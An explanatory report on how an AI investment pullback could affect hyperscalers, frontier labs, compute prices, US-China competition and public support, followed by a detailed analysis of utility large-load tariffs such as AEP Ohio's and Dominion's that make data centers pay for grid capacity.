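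Cloud companies often commit to leases that last longer than their contracts with AI labs. Some hyperscaler leases run for 30 years, whereas OpenAI's contract with Oracle runs for five. If OpenAI left or failed, Oracle would still owe its landlords. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that the hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments by March 2026, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

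If an AI lab can't pay its cloud company, the company might give it more time, accept shares instead of cash, or end the contract and use the machines for something else. Taking shares would let the lab keep training but give the cloud company more say in what it does. Ending the contract would remove a competitor if the cloud company has its own lab, as Google does. But Google also has a reason to be patient with Anthropic, because it owns part of the company and would lose both the rent and the value of its stake if Anthropic failed.

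The value of such stakes would probably fall just when the rent was in doubt. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment in the third quarter of 2025. Such gains can reverse. A year later, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion paper loss on its equity investments, which one analyst attributed to its SpaceX holding. Neither entry involved cash, but paper losses make it harder to defend investing more in a struggling lab.

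Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position "to strangle OpenAI" while it developed competing models. OpenAI has since signed with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic has added CoreWeave and SpaceX to its two main suppliers, so no single cloud company can now cut off either lab. That protection could weaken in a pullback if some suppliers ran short of money and a lab had to rely on the few that had not. But Oracle depends on OpenAI almost as much as the reverse, and would gain little by forcing its largest customer into bankruptcy.

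Antitrust authorities might stop a hyperscaler from buying a failing lab outright. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. That July, American, British and EU competition authorities issued a joint statement of concern about such deals. But a license combined with mass hiring, as at Inflection, is not formally a merger, and neither is a large compute contract with a minority stake. US merger law's failing-firm defense can also permit a purchase if the target would otherwise close and no other available buyer would raise fewer competition concerns. Companies are most likely to meet those conditions in a severe slump. Antitrust law would therefore make the largest takeovers slower and less certain, but would do less to prevent labs from becoming dependent on hyperscalers.

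### Why the market may support only a few labs

Korinek and Vipra give reasons to expect concentration even without a crash. Training a frontier model is expensive upfront, but serving each additional customer costs little. The same model can also write code, plan a holiday and check a contract, so a lab can spread the cost of training over many markets. Both features favor large producers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year.

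A simple model shows how this limits the number of labs. Suppose N equal labs share a yearly revenue R and keep a fraction m of it after the cost of serving customers. Each must spend F a year on training and research to stay at the frontier. A lab can cover that cost only if mR/N is at least F, so the market can support at most

N = mR/F.

A market with revenue of $200 billion, a margin of 50% and a frontier cost of $20 billion per lab can support five labs. If the cost triples while revenue doubles, it can support three. Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

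In a pullback, revenue and spending might both stop rising. If revenue stayed at $200 billion and every lab held its spending at $20 billion, the market could still support five labs. But the amount a lab must spend to compete depends on what the best-funded lab spends, because the others must keep up with it. If one lab raised its spending to $60 billion while revenue stayed the same, only one lab could cover its costs. The case for concentration therefore depends on the rich labs continuing to spend when the poor ones can't. Alphabet could afford to keep spending, though its shareholders might object.

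Google also has an advantage in chips. Its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents, so it depends much less on Nvidia than its competitors do. Rivals can get some of the benefit by renting or buying custom chips, but the company that designs the chips decides who gets them first when they are scarce. Anthropic trains on Google's and Amazon's chips, and Amazon intends to sell its Trainium chips outside AWS from late 2027.

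Korinek and Vipra compare AI with digital platforms, where many firms entered, lost money for years and then failed or sold out until a few remained. AI models lack network effects, one of the main causes of that pattern, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But a lab with better internal models can use them to do research faster and extend its lead, which platforms could not do. This advantage matters more than it did in 2024 because agents now do part of the labs' research. A lab that had to cut its compute would lose some of the agents' help as well as its training runs.

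The record up to 2024 gives some reason to doubt this view. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had better models than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models in two to three years, according to 鲍's *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. Jassy has an interest in this outcome, because Amazon sells access to many companies' models. xAI's rise shows only that someone willing to spend enough can enter, and few would be willing in a pullback.

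Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better reason to doubt that a few firms would control what AI can do. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that open-weight models from developers such as DeepSeek were not far behind the frontier. Chatham House expects that customers in poorer countries would turn to cheap Chinese models if American labs raised their prices to survive. Chatham House based its forecast of a bust partly on a plateau in AI progress that didn't happen, but its argument about prices holds even without a plateau.

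Open weights don't spread compute in the same way. Amazon already offers two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, through its own cloud, so a business that leaves OpenAI for an open model may still be paying a hyperscaler. Developers also need compute to train the next version, and Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta gave away its early models largely because it had started late and could not compete by selling them. A pullback that removed the labs in second and third place would remove the companies with the most reason to give their models away.

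## The view that the race would continue on cheap compute or public money

Existing data centers would mostly still work after a pullback, so some people expect labs to go on training models with the same equipment at lower prices. Others expect governments to replace the lost investment for fear of losing to a rival country. Either would keep the race going, but only public money would require a political decision.

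### Cheap compute after a slump

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the growth of AI compute, points out that cloud companies can't cut back as quickly as labs can, because they have already built their data centers. A slump would therefore hurt cloud companies most and leave them with more compute than their customers want. The resulting drop in prices might make up for much of the funding the labs lost. Nesov thinks the labs have more to fear from losing the backing of technology giants.

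Prices could fall a long way, because the owners have already paid for the chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus costs about $140 million a year, less than an eighth of what the campus loses in book value. Staff and maintenance add to the running costs, but the owner owes any debt whether or not the chips run. As long as the rent exceeds the running costs, the owner loses less by renting the chips out cheaply than by switching them off.

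Suppose a lab spends $100 on 100 units of compute, and a slump then cuts its budget by 40% and rental prices by 50%. It now has $60 and pays 50 cents a unit, so it can rent 120 units, 20% more than before. In general, if the budget falls by a fraction b and the price by a fraction d, the lab's compute changes by a factor of

(1 − b)/(1 − d),

and the lab gains whenever prices fall further than its budget.

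But prices depend on budgets. If every customer spent 40% less and all the chips stayed in use, prices would fall by 40% and everyone would have as much compute as before. A lab whose budget falls by 40% gets 20% more compute only if total spending on rent halves, meaning other customers have cut back more than it has. A slump would move compute toward the users whose budgets held up best, and the total would shrink only if owners switched chips off. This is good evidence against the idea that a bust would stop AI research, but a lab that depends on investors could still lose compute, since its budget might fall more than most.

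Long contracts also reduce the benefit. If the lab must keep renting a share s of its original compute at the old price, its new total, as a multiple of the old one, is

s + (0.6 − s)/0.5 = 1.2 − s.

With a fifth of its compute under contract, the lab gains nothing, and with half under contract it ends up with 30% less compute. OpenAI would have to renegotiate its $300 billion Oracle contract to get the lower price, while a startup that rents by the month would get it at once. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, has similarly argued that falling GPU prices would mainly harm investors, while founders would benefit.

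Nesov also expected Meta and xAI to suffer less than the cloud companies, because neither rented out compute. But xAI's successor, SpaceX, now rents a whole data center to Anthropic and would lose income if rents fell. Labs could prepare for a slump by raising a large sum beforehand, but venture investors often pay in installments and may hold back the later ones.

Cheap compute might also change what researchers work on. With less pressure to release products, some would use the idle machines to try new model designs, provided someone still paid their salaries. A design that needed much less compute could speed up progress after the slump.

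Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected in 2025 that a crash would do little to delay dangerous superintelligence. Todd similarly expects a delay of a couple of years. A comment in the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 could use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those deployed when the comment was written, and that a bust might reduce that total to as little as a third. Even a cut that large would leave a rise of roughly 70 to 130 times, and at the projected rate of growth it would amount to a delay of about a year. The estimate is informal, and a pullback lasting many years could have a larger effect.

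### When the old chips need replacing

The surplus would last only as long as the chips, or three to six years if Semler's range for servers is right. It could end sooner if low prices attracted new users. Much of it might suit experiments and serving customers better than the largest training runs, which need many chips with fast connections between them.

Rents have to rise once the chips need replacing, because nobody will buy new ones unless the expected rent covers the purchase price as well as the electricity. If the lab's budget is still 40% lower at that point, it can afford only 60% of the compute it would have had without the slump, down from 120% when rents were low.

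That could still be more compute than the lab started with. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, it will be 3.3 times as high after three years, so the lab would have about twice its original compute. A competitor with an unchanged budget would have 3.3 times its original compute. The surplus could hide this gap for a few years, and a lab that used the time to win paying customers might never fall behind.

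Nesov doesn't think cheap equipment can replace new investment indefinitely. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would take until about 2050. The nearly fivefold rise in Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 makes such a long slowdown less likely. Cheap compute could keep the labs going through a slump of two or three years, but it couldn't sustain the growth of the past decade.

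### Whether an American bust would help China

Chatham House argues that a bust in the United States could speed China's rise. Chinese AI draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and universities, smaller firms and hedge funds develop it alongside the big technology companies. Chinese developers have mostly pursued practical uses and gradual improvements, so they depend less on investors who expect a breakthrough. American companies short of money would concentrate on customers who pay high prices and on the military. Chinese companies could take over the markets that American companies left, as they have with mobile phones, solar power and electric vehicles. They could also build AI into the Digital Silk Road, China's program of digital infrastructure abroad. Each added layer of Chinese technology would make it harder for a country to switch suppliers.

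This argument is stronger for the competition for customers than for the race to build the most capable models. A cheap model can win most users in a poorer country without being the best in the world, but training the best one takes a great deal of compute. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 1 million H100 equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone was using. If that stock tripled every year, it would reach about 28 million by the end of 2028, about a quarter of the 115 million projected for the world if hyperscalers halved their spending. Tripling every year is also an optimistic assumption, because Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has been falling.

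Governments can fund buildings and power stations more easily than they can obtain advanced chips. They can also create stranded assets by building data centers that have no customers. Using idle Chinese chips would help only a little. Even if half of all the chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 had been idle, using them would have added only about 500,000 H100 equivalents, less than SpaceXAI alone was using.

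A change in American chip controls could matter more. Chatham House suggests that after a bust, the United States might impose new controls to protect its lead, though smuggling would weaken them and they might push China to develop better chips. A bust could just as well create pressure to loosen controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, reports that Trump has since pushed for American technology companies to get more access to the Chinese market, while lawmakers from both parties investigate whether restricted chips reached China. If American customers halved their orders, Nvidia would have far more reason to lobby for exports. Chinese labs might then gain more from the chips American companies no longer wanted than from any subsidy.

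### Public support for American AI companies

Comments by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the question of a federal bailout for the AI industry. In November 2025, US officials ruled out a backstop, meaning a promise to cover losses, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

A year later the president intervened directly to support the largest AI chip maker. On November 23, 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, reversing a decision less than two weeks old, after Trump reportedly dialed into its meeting to argue for Huang's return. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day. Trump claimed to have "stopped a market collapse," though *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) finds that the share price record is messier than his claim suggests. *Why Trump believed he needed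 to get Jensen Huang back on top* (PBS News, 2026) attributes the effort to Trump having staked the country's economic growth on AI. The episode is good evidence that he wants to prevent a crash, but weaker evidence that he would spend public money to do so, because the call required none.

The next day, Trump said he had considered having the government own part of Nvidia (EconoTimes, *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia*, 2026). White House officials urged serious consideration of the idea, but by December 1 Trump had not raised it with the company, and nobody had disclosed a size, price or timeline (EconoTimes, *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent warned against the idea (Charles, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*, 2026).

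Such a purchase would fit the Trump administration's record. *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (CBS News, 2026) calls that number unprecedented, and an expert quoted in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the administration's approach as "chaotic state capitalism." But a stake in Nvidia would do little for a struggling lab. The money would go to the selling shareholders if the government bought existing shares, or to Nvidia if it bought new ones, and labs would still have to pay for their chips.

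Proposals for public stakes in the labs themselves have mostly been about sharing their gains:

- In June 2026, Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in firms such as OpenAI, which was worth about $850 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found that no legal mechanism existed for it.
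- In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake.
- In October, Trump told TIME that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

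Altman's plan would not fund training through a slump, because a lab that gives shares away receives no cash. It would, however, give the government a reason to care whether the labs survived. If the government instead bought new shares worth 5% of an $850 billion valuation, OpenAI would receive about $43 billion, or roughly ten months of the compute spending it expected for 2026. If a crash halved the valuation, the same percentage would cover about five months.

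Critics say a rescue is already under way in less obvious forms. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They count three recent measures as covert: a permitting and energy bill that the Senate passed in November, a Securities and Exchange Commission decision to exempt some data center debt from important rules, and a White House request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents.

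The permitting bill is a bailout only in a loose sense, since easier permits help only companies that still have money to build. The exemption for data center debt is closer to one. It makes the debt easier to package and sell, which could delay a pullback and spread the losses more widely if one came. None of the three would cover a lab's expenses after investors stopped funding it.

An overt bailout would probably need a vote in Congress, where Democrats take the majority in January 2027. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), from the campaign group Revolving Door Project, asks Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Opposition might soften if a crash threatened banks or pensions, but Congress could then protect lenders and savers without saving the labs. For example, guaranteeing a data center's debt would not fund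 a lab's next model.

Military contracts could fund the labs without a formal bailout. Chatham House expects labs to pursue them to survive, and notes that the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $90 billion a year on compute. If investors withdrew and that spending fell by 40%, it would take $36 billion a year to replace the lost money. At that level, the government would be paying for the development of frontier models and would expect some control over it.

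### From companies to states

A race between companies would become one between states if governments decided how much compute went into training and based the decision on what other governments were doing. Public ownership alone would not have this effect, because the government could hold a tenth of every American lab and leave the managers to compete as before. Once governments set the amount of compute, a lab could no longer drop out for lack of money, or slow down because its own managers thought it wise. An investment pullback makes such government control more likely, because a government that is the only willing investor can set the terms.

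Governments could also use the same control to slow development. In the TIME interview, Trump also threatened penalties for rogue AI agents. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor*, reports that progressives looking ahead to the 2028 election are already considering how to use public stakes in companies for their own goals. An agreement between two governments would also involve fewer parties than one among all the frontier labs, though military secrecy would make it harder for each side to verify the other's compliance. Chatham House is pessimistic about international rules after a bust. It expects the United States and its allies to concentrate on military uses and China on civilian ones, with both still putting the race first.

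However, fear of China doesn't automatically lead to public funding. Bessent cites China in rejecting a pause, but he still opposes the government buying a stake in the company that makes most of America's AI chips.

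## Making data centers pay for the power built for them

The public can also pay for AI through electricity bills, without a vote in Congress. A utility that builds a power line or plant for a data center normally spreads the cost over decades and over many customers. If the data center never opens or closes early, other customers have to cover the remaining cost. To prevent this, regulators in many states have approved large-load tariffs, which make very large customers pay even for power they don't use. These tariffs can greatly reduce what households lose on a single failed project, but they offer less protection against many failures at once. They also favor companies with strong credit.

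### How a utility recovers its costs

A regulated utility can't set its own prices. A state commission decides how much it may collect from customers each year, a sum called the revenue requirement. Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Headlines*, a report from the energy consultancy E3, define it as

revenue requirement = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return).

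Customers repay the original cost slowly, through yearly depreciation charges, because power plants and lines often last 30 to 50 years or more. The rate base is the part they have not yet repaid, and the allowed return compensates the lenders and shareholders who put up the money. The commission divides the total among households, businesses and other classes of customer, roughly according to the costs each class causes.

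Most of these costs are fixed. When a large customer leaves, the utility saves on fuel but still has to pay for the line. At the next rate case, the proceeding in which the commission resets prices, the utility asks to spread the same fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours, which would raise the price of each one. The commission can refuse to let the utility pass on spending it finds imprudent, and shareholders then take the loss. But a utility that built a line for a customer with a signed contract has a good argument that it acted prudently.

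A cooperative has no outside shareholders to take a loss. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expects data centers to account for more than 95% of its energy sales by 2032, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. If they left, the members who buy the rest would own a network that the cooperative had built mostly for data centers.

The risk also depends on who owns the power plants. In Virginia and Wisconsin, utilities own them, and their customers bear much of the risk of building too many. In Ohio, utilities own only the wires, and independent companies build power plants and sell their output at market prices. Those companies' investors lose money if nobody needs a plant, but households still pay more when demand from data centers pushes up the market price.

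### The terms of a large-load tariff

Utilities have adopted these tariffs quickly. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, a second E3 report (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), counts at least 38 since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. One of the best documented belongs to AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP). In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio to study an expected 30,000 MW of new demand, roughly three times the peak demand of all its existing customers. The state commission approved the tariff in July 2025 and told the company to lift the freeze.

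The most important clause sets a minimum payment. Large customers pay for the wires according to their demand, the most power they draw at any one time. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, new data centers of 25 MW or more pay for at least a set share of the capacity in their contract, whether or not they use it. The share is about 60% for the smallest sites and rises to 85% for sites above roughly 117 MW. It was 65% under the previous tariff, according to *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a summary by the law firm Vorys.

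The contract covers a ramp-up period of up to four years, while the customer fills its site, and then eight full years. During the ramp-up, the contracted capacity may start at half the final amount and rise to 90%. A customer can leave after five of the eight full years if it pays an exit fee of three years' minimum charges. With a four-year ramp-up, a customer that leaves at that point has had nine years of service and pays for three more, so it pays the minimum for twelve years whether it leaves early or stays.

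Collateral protects the utility if the customer can't pay. AEP Ohio requires each customer to provide a guarantee or security worth half the total minimum charges over the contract. It waives this only for companies that have credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash worth more than ten times the required collateral. A financial sponsor can meet this test for the customer by co-signing the contract.

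Under a separate agreement for the construction period, a customer that cancels, or delays by more than a year, must repay everything AEP Ohio has spent on the local connection. This obligation ends once the connection is complete, and it doesn't cover regional lines. In a letter to applicants, AEP Ohio (2025) said it could serve none of the new projects until a large regional upgrade entered service in late 2031. It expected the upgrade to be a 765-kilovolt line from Indiana. Such lines serve many customers, and no single developer that cancels has to repay their cost.

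Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers, in Northern Virginia, has adopted a similar tariff. Dominion owns power plants, so its tariff covers those too.

| Clause | AEP Ohio | Dominion, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Lines and substations | Lines, substations and power plants |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | 85% for lines and substations, 60% for power plants |
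| Contract length | Up to 4 years of ramp, plus 8 | 14 years |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, waived for the strongest companies | Most of the first year's bill, or more for companies with weak credit |
| Leaving early | Three years of minimum charges, after five full years | Minimum charges for the contract period, payable at once |

### A 500 MW customer that uses 200

Suppose a company signs up for 500 MW in Ohio but fills only 40% of its site, so its demand never exceeds 200 MW.

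| Billing rule | Demand the customer pays for | Contracted capacity nobody pays for |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 200 MW | 300 MW |
| Earlier 65% minimum | 325 MW | 175 MW |
| Current 85% minimum | 425 MW | 75 MW |

The current rule makes the customer pay for 225 MW that it doesn't use and leaves others to cover 75 MW. The rule covers none of the cost of a power plant that someone built expecting to sell the other 300 MW.

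Suppose AEP Ohio spent $1 billion on lines and substations for this customer, that they last 40 years, and that the allowed return is 8% a year on the unpaid balance. This example leaves out running costs, taxes and the ramp. Depreciation is $25 million a year, and the return starts at $80 million a year and falls as customers repay the balance. Over twelve years, depreciation and the return total $1.13 billion. The customer pays 85% of that, or $959 million, and everyone else pays $169 million. Without a minimum, the customer would pay $451 million.

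However, most of that money goes to the return. After 12 of the 40 years, the balance has fallen by only $300 million, leaving $700 million unpaid. The unpaid balance would be the same if the customer had used and paid for all 500 MW. If nobody replaced that customer, other customers would owe the $700 million plus about $810 million in returns over the next 28 years. The minimum payment protects well against a customer using less than it promised, but it does little about the mismatch between a 12-year contract and a 40-year asset. Only a longer contract, faster depreciation or a new customer would fix that mismatch.

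In practice the amounts would differ, because utilities charge an average price for the whole network instead of billing each customer for its own line. Another data center might want the connection. But Advait Arun, who studies energy finance at the nonprofit Center for Public Enterprise, doubts that a utility could easily reuse hundreds of megawatts after a market correction. He told Utility Dive, "we don't really have anything else that could take up that space."

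Bertolacini and colleagues modeled an even worse case, in which Dominion builds for a 100 MW data center that never opens. Other customers would have had to cover $415 million in present value under the old terms, compared with $57 million under the new tariff, a reduction of 86%. But the model counts the minimum charges as revenue, so the lower figure depends on the company still being able to pay after abandoning its data center. If the company went bankrupt, the utility would get the collateral and whatever it could recover in court. The researchers also consider the worst case very unlikely because Dominion could give the capacity to another large user or sell it in the wholesale market. That is reasonable for one failed project, but in a pullback many customers might give up capacity at the same time.

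Utilities could still avoid some of the loss by canceling plants they had not yet started. New gas plants now take at least several years to obtain, and Arun expects utilities to cancel some if data centers can no longer pay for them.

### Requests for data centers that may never exist

Until recently, a developer could ask a utility for power at almost no cost. A developer that wanted one campus had good reason to apply to several utilities and build wherever it could connect first. Each utility might then count the same campus in its forecast. Other developers applied without land, a tenant or financing, hoping to sell the site once they had secured power.

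AEP Ohio presents its tariff as a filter for such requests. Of the expected 30,000 MW, developers asked for formal studies of 36 sites totaling 13,023 MW. After seeing the contracts, they signed for 5,642 MW, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

A study cost at most $100,000, which is trivial for a project worth billions, but applicants also had to control a specific site and already knew the tariff's terms. The first drop therefore suggests that many requests were never serious. The second drop is harder to interpret because AEP Ohio told applicants that service would start in late 2031 or 2033, and a developer with a real tenant might have gone elsewhere to get power sooner.

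The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members don't want to pay for speculative power lines, disputes the 30,000 MW starting point. Its president says AEP made that claim for the media, never used it in planning, and has not reduced the forecast it gives to PJM, the regional grid operator. The association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) reports that the commission's staff found AEP Ohio had overstated load growth in a rate proposal and counted some data center demand more than once. AEP accepted the corrected numbers. The association is challenging the tariff in court, so its interpretation is partisan, but double counting by the utility is a serious error.

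National estimates also suggest that many planned data centers will not open. Sightline Climate, a market research firm, estimates that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might not materialize. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) cite this estimate and Wood Mackenzie's finding that new announcements fell by half between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The fall in new announcements is weak support for Sightline's estimate, which concerns projects already announced. Projects that aren't speculative can also fail, since a well-funded developer can still lose its permit or wait too long for equipment.

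Inflated demand forecasts can raise bills before anyone builds anything. The grid operator PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand. If the forecast is too high, PJM buys more capacity than it needs, and customers pay for the excess.

The data centers that AEP Ohio signed up before the tariff are a bigger concern than those that dropped out. They account for 12,219 MW, more than two-thirds of the company's contracted data center capacity, and they are exempt from the new terms, though AEP Ohio says a pending rate case could change that. In August 2026 the commission ordered further protections for other customers (Ford, 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*).

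Other critics argue that the tariff is too harsh. Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from a free-market think tank, warns that it could drive data centers to other states. So far the largest developers don't seem deterred. In October 2026 AEP's contracted large loads across all its states reached 84,000 MW, up 22%, mainly because of one data center in Ohio. That project, by the developer SB Energy, would draw 10,400 MW, about as much as all AEP Ohio's customers at their recent peak. Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, reports that AEP is also raising its own investment. Signed contracts are much better evidence of demand than requests, but when a utility relies on a few huge customers, the failure of one can matter as much as hundreds of speculative applications.

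### Whether data centers raise other customers' bills

E3 argues that large customers can lower everyone else's bills. A data center draws power steadily, with average use at 80–90% of its peak, compared with 30–40% for households. It therefore buys far more electricity from the same power lines and pays a larger share of their fixed cost. In the base case Bertolacini and colleagues modeled for Dominion, a 100 MW data center brings in $836 million and costs $799 million to serve, which leaves $37 million to reduce other bills. With cheaper sources of power, the benefit rises to $166 million. With more expensive ones, it becomes a loss of $92 million.

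Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. Texas and Virginia, where demand grew most, had the smallest increases in electricity prices, while California and New York had the largest increases even though demand fell. One of the studies, also by E3, found that Amazon's sites in four utility areas paid an average of $3.4 million each above the cost of serving them.

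CloudHQ, a data center developer, funded the first report, and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, funded the second. Each sponsor reviewed its report before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own. E3 also reports evidence that doesn't suit the sponsors. A Georgia Tech working paper found that electricity prices rose slightly, on average, after a county got its first data center. Demand growth, mostly from data centers, accounted for about half of the increase in capacity prices in PJM's auction for 2025–2026.

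Projections are more worrying than the historical record. ICF, another consultancy, expects household electricity prices to rise by 15% to 40% by 2030 unless states adopt new tariffs, according to Klaus and MacCarthy.

Differences in spare capacity explain much of this disagreement. A grid with unused lines and power plants can serve a data center at little extra cost, so the new revenue lowers the average price. Once the grid is full, the utility has to build, and new plants and lines can cost more than the old ones that set today's prices. Many of the studies cover a period when there were fewer data centers and the grid had more room. They are good evidence that data centers don't automatically raise bills, but they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of connecting tens of thousands of megawatts within a few years.

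Large-load tariffs address only part of the problem. AEP Ohio's tariff makes data centers pay for wires, but it can't stop them from bidding up the price of power. In its load study for the 36 applicants, AEP Ohio assumed there would be enough power plants and did not consider the effect on prices.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues that the tariff itself will raise costs. Its *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites testimony from the association's own expert that the minimum payments could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers." It also notes that AEP told investors the minimums were increasing its revenue. A utility that earns a return on what it builds does gain from contracts that justify building more. But under the settlement, AEP Ohio must record exit fees and seized collateral as a regulatory liability, according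 to POWER Magazine, so it can't simply keep them as profit.

Ohio's official consumer advocate supports the tariff. In March 2026 it defended the commission's decision before the state Supreme Court, where the manufacturers had appealed, as reported in Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

### The White House pledge and federal rules

On March 4, 2026, President Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The companies promised to build, bring or buy the generation their data centers need and to pay for all necessary grid upgrades. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity. As written, the pledge is stricter than the Ohio and Virginia tariffs, which stop at 85% and leave out some costs.

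Klaus and MacCarthy welcome the pledge but argue that it won't protect anyone until states turn it into enforceable rules. States, not the federal government, regulate what utilities charge their customers, and only some states have adopted parts of the pledge. Georgia's legislature considered but didn't pass a bill to stop utilities from charging other customers for data centers' costs. Texas made large customers pay for their connections upfront but rejected a requirement for separate tariffs. Klaus and MacCarthy suggest that the national association of state utility commissioners or an independent body write a model tariff for states to copy. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though Klaus and MacCarthy ask for more in their commentary than those companies have accepted in the past.

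The dispute in Ohio shows why enforcement matters. In October 2024, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Data Center Coalition backed a rival settlement, according to the state's utility commission (PUCO, 2025). The consumer advocate says that plan would have put more of the cost on households. The companies may have changed their minds since, but the pledge sets no contract length and requires no collateral. It would also be least reliable in a pullback, because OpenAI can keep its promise to pay for unused power only if it has the money.

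Federal regulators have focused on how quickly large customers can connect. The Energy Department proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, take charge of all large connections to the transmission lines it regulates. FERC did not go that far, and in June 2026 it instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules. The orders did not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

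In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large customers that had not brought generation to match their demand. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The decision suggests that FERC will not let grid operators take over the job of state commissions.

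All six operators filed new proposals in mid-November. PJM wants to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year process. It would connect some customers sooner if they could reduce their use within five minutes when asked. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, proposes a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee and would charge customers for upgrades even if they never built their sites, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. If FERC accepts these terms, they should discourage duplicate requests across state lines, which a single state's tariff can't do. They were still proposals at the end of November, and even if they take effect, states will decide how much of the cost reaches household bills.

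### Which companies can meet the terms

Application fees hardly matter to a company building a large data center, but collateral can. Suppose a customer's minimum charges in Ohio rise to $100 million a year as slowly as the rules permit. The charges would total about $1.09 billion over twelve years, and the customer would have to post about $540 million in collateral. It would be exempt only if it had the required credit ratings and more than $5.4 billion in cash.

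Meta could easily pass the cash test, but Oracle's credit rating is too low, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no public rating. If a neocloud had to set aside half a billion dollars, it would have that much less to spend on chips. It could buy a guarantee from a bank instead, but banks charge weak borrowers more. A lab could ask a cloud company to co-sign, but the lab would then depend even more on companies that may be its competitors.

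Some of the rules help smaller companies. Data centers below 25 MW are exempt, and those just above that size have a lower minimum payment. AEP Ohio counts sites under common ownership together, so a large company can't qualify by splitting up a project. These rules don't help a lab that wants to train frontier models, because it needs hundreds of megawatts. Companies that signed before July 2025 also have an advantage over later ones because they remain exempt from the tariff.

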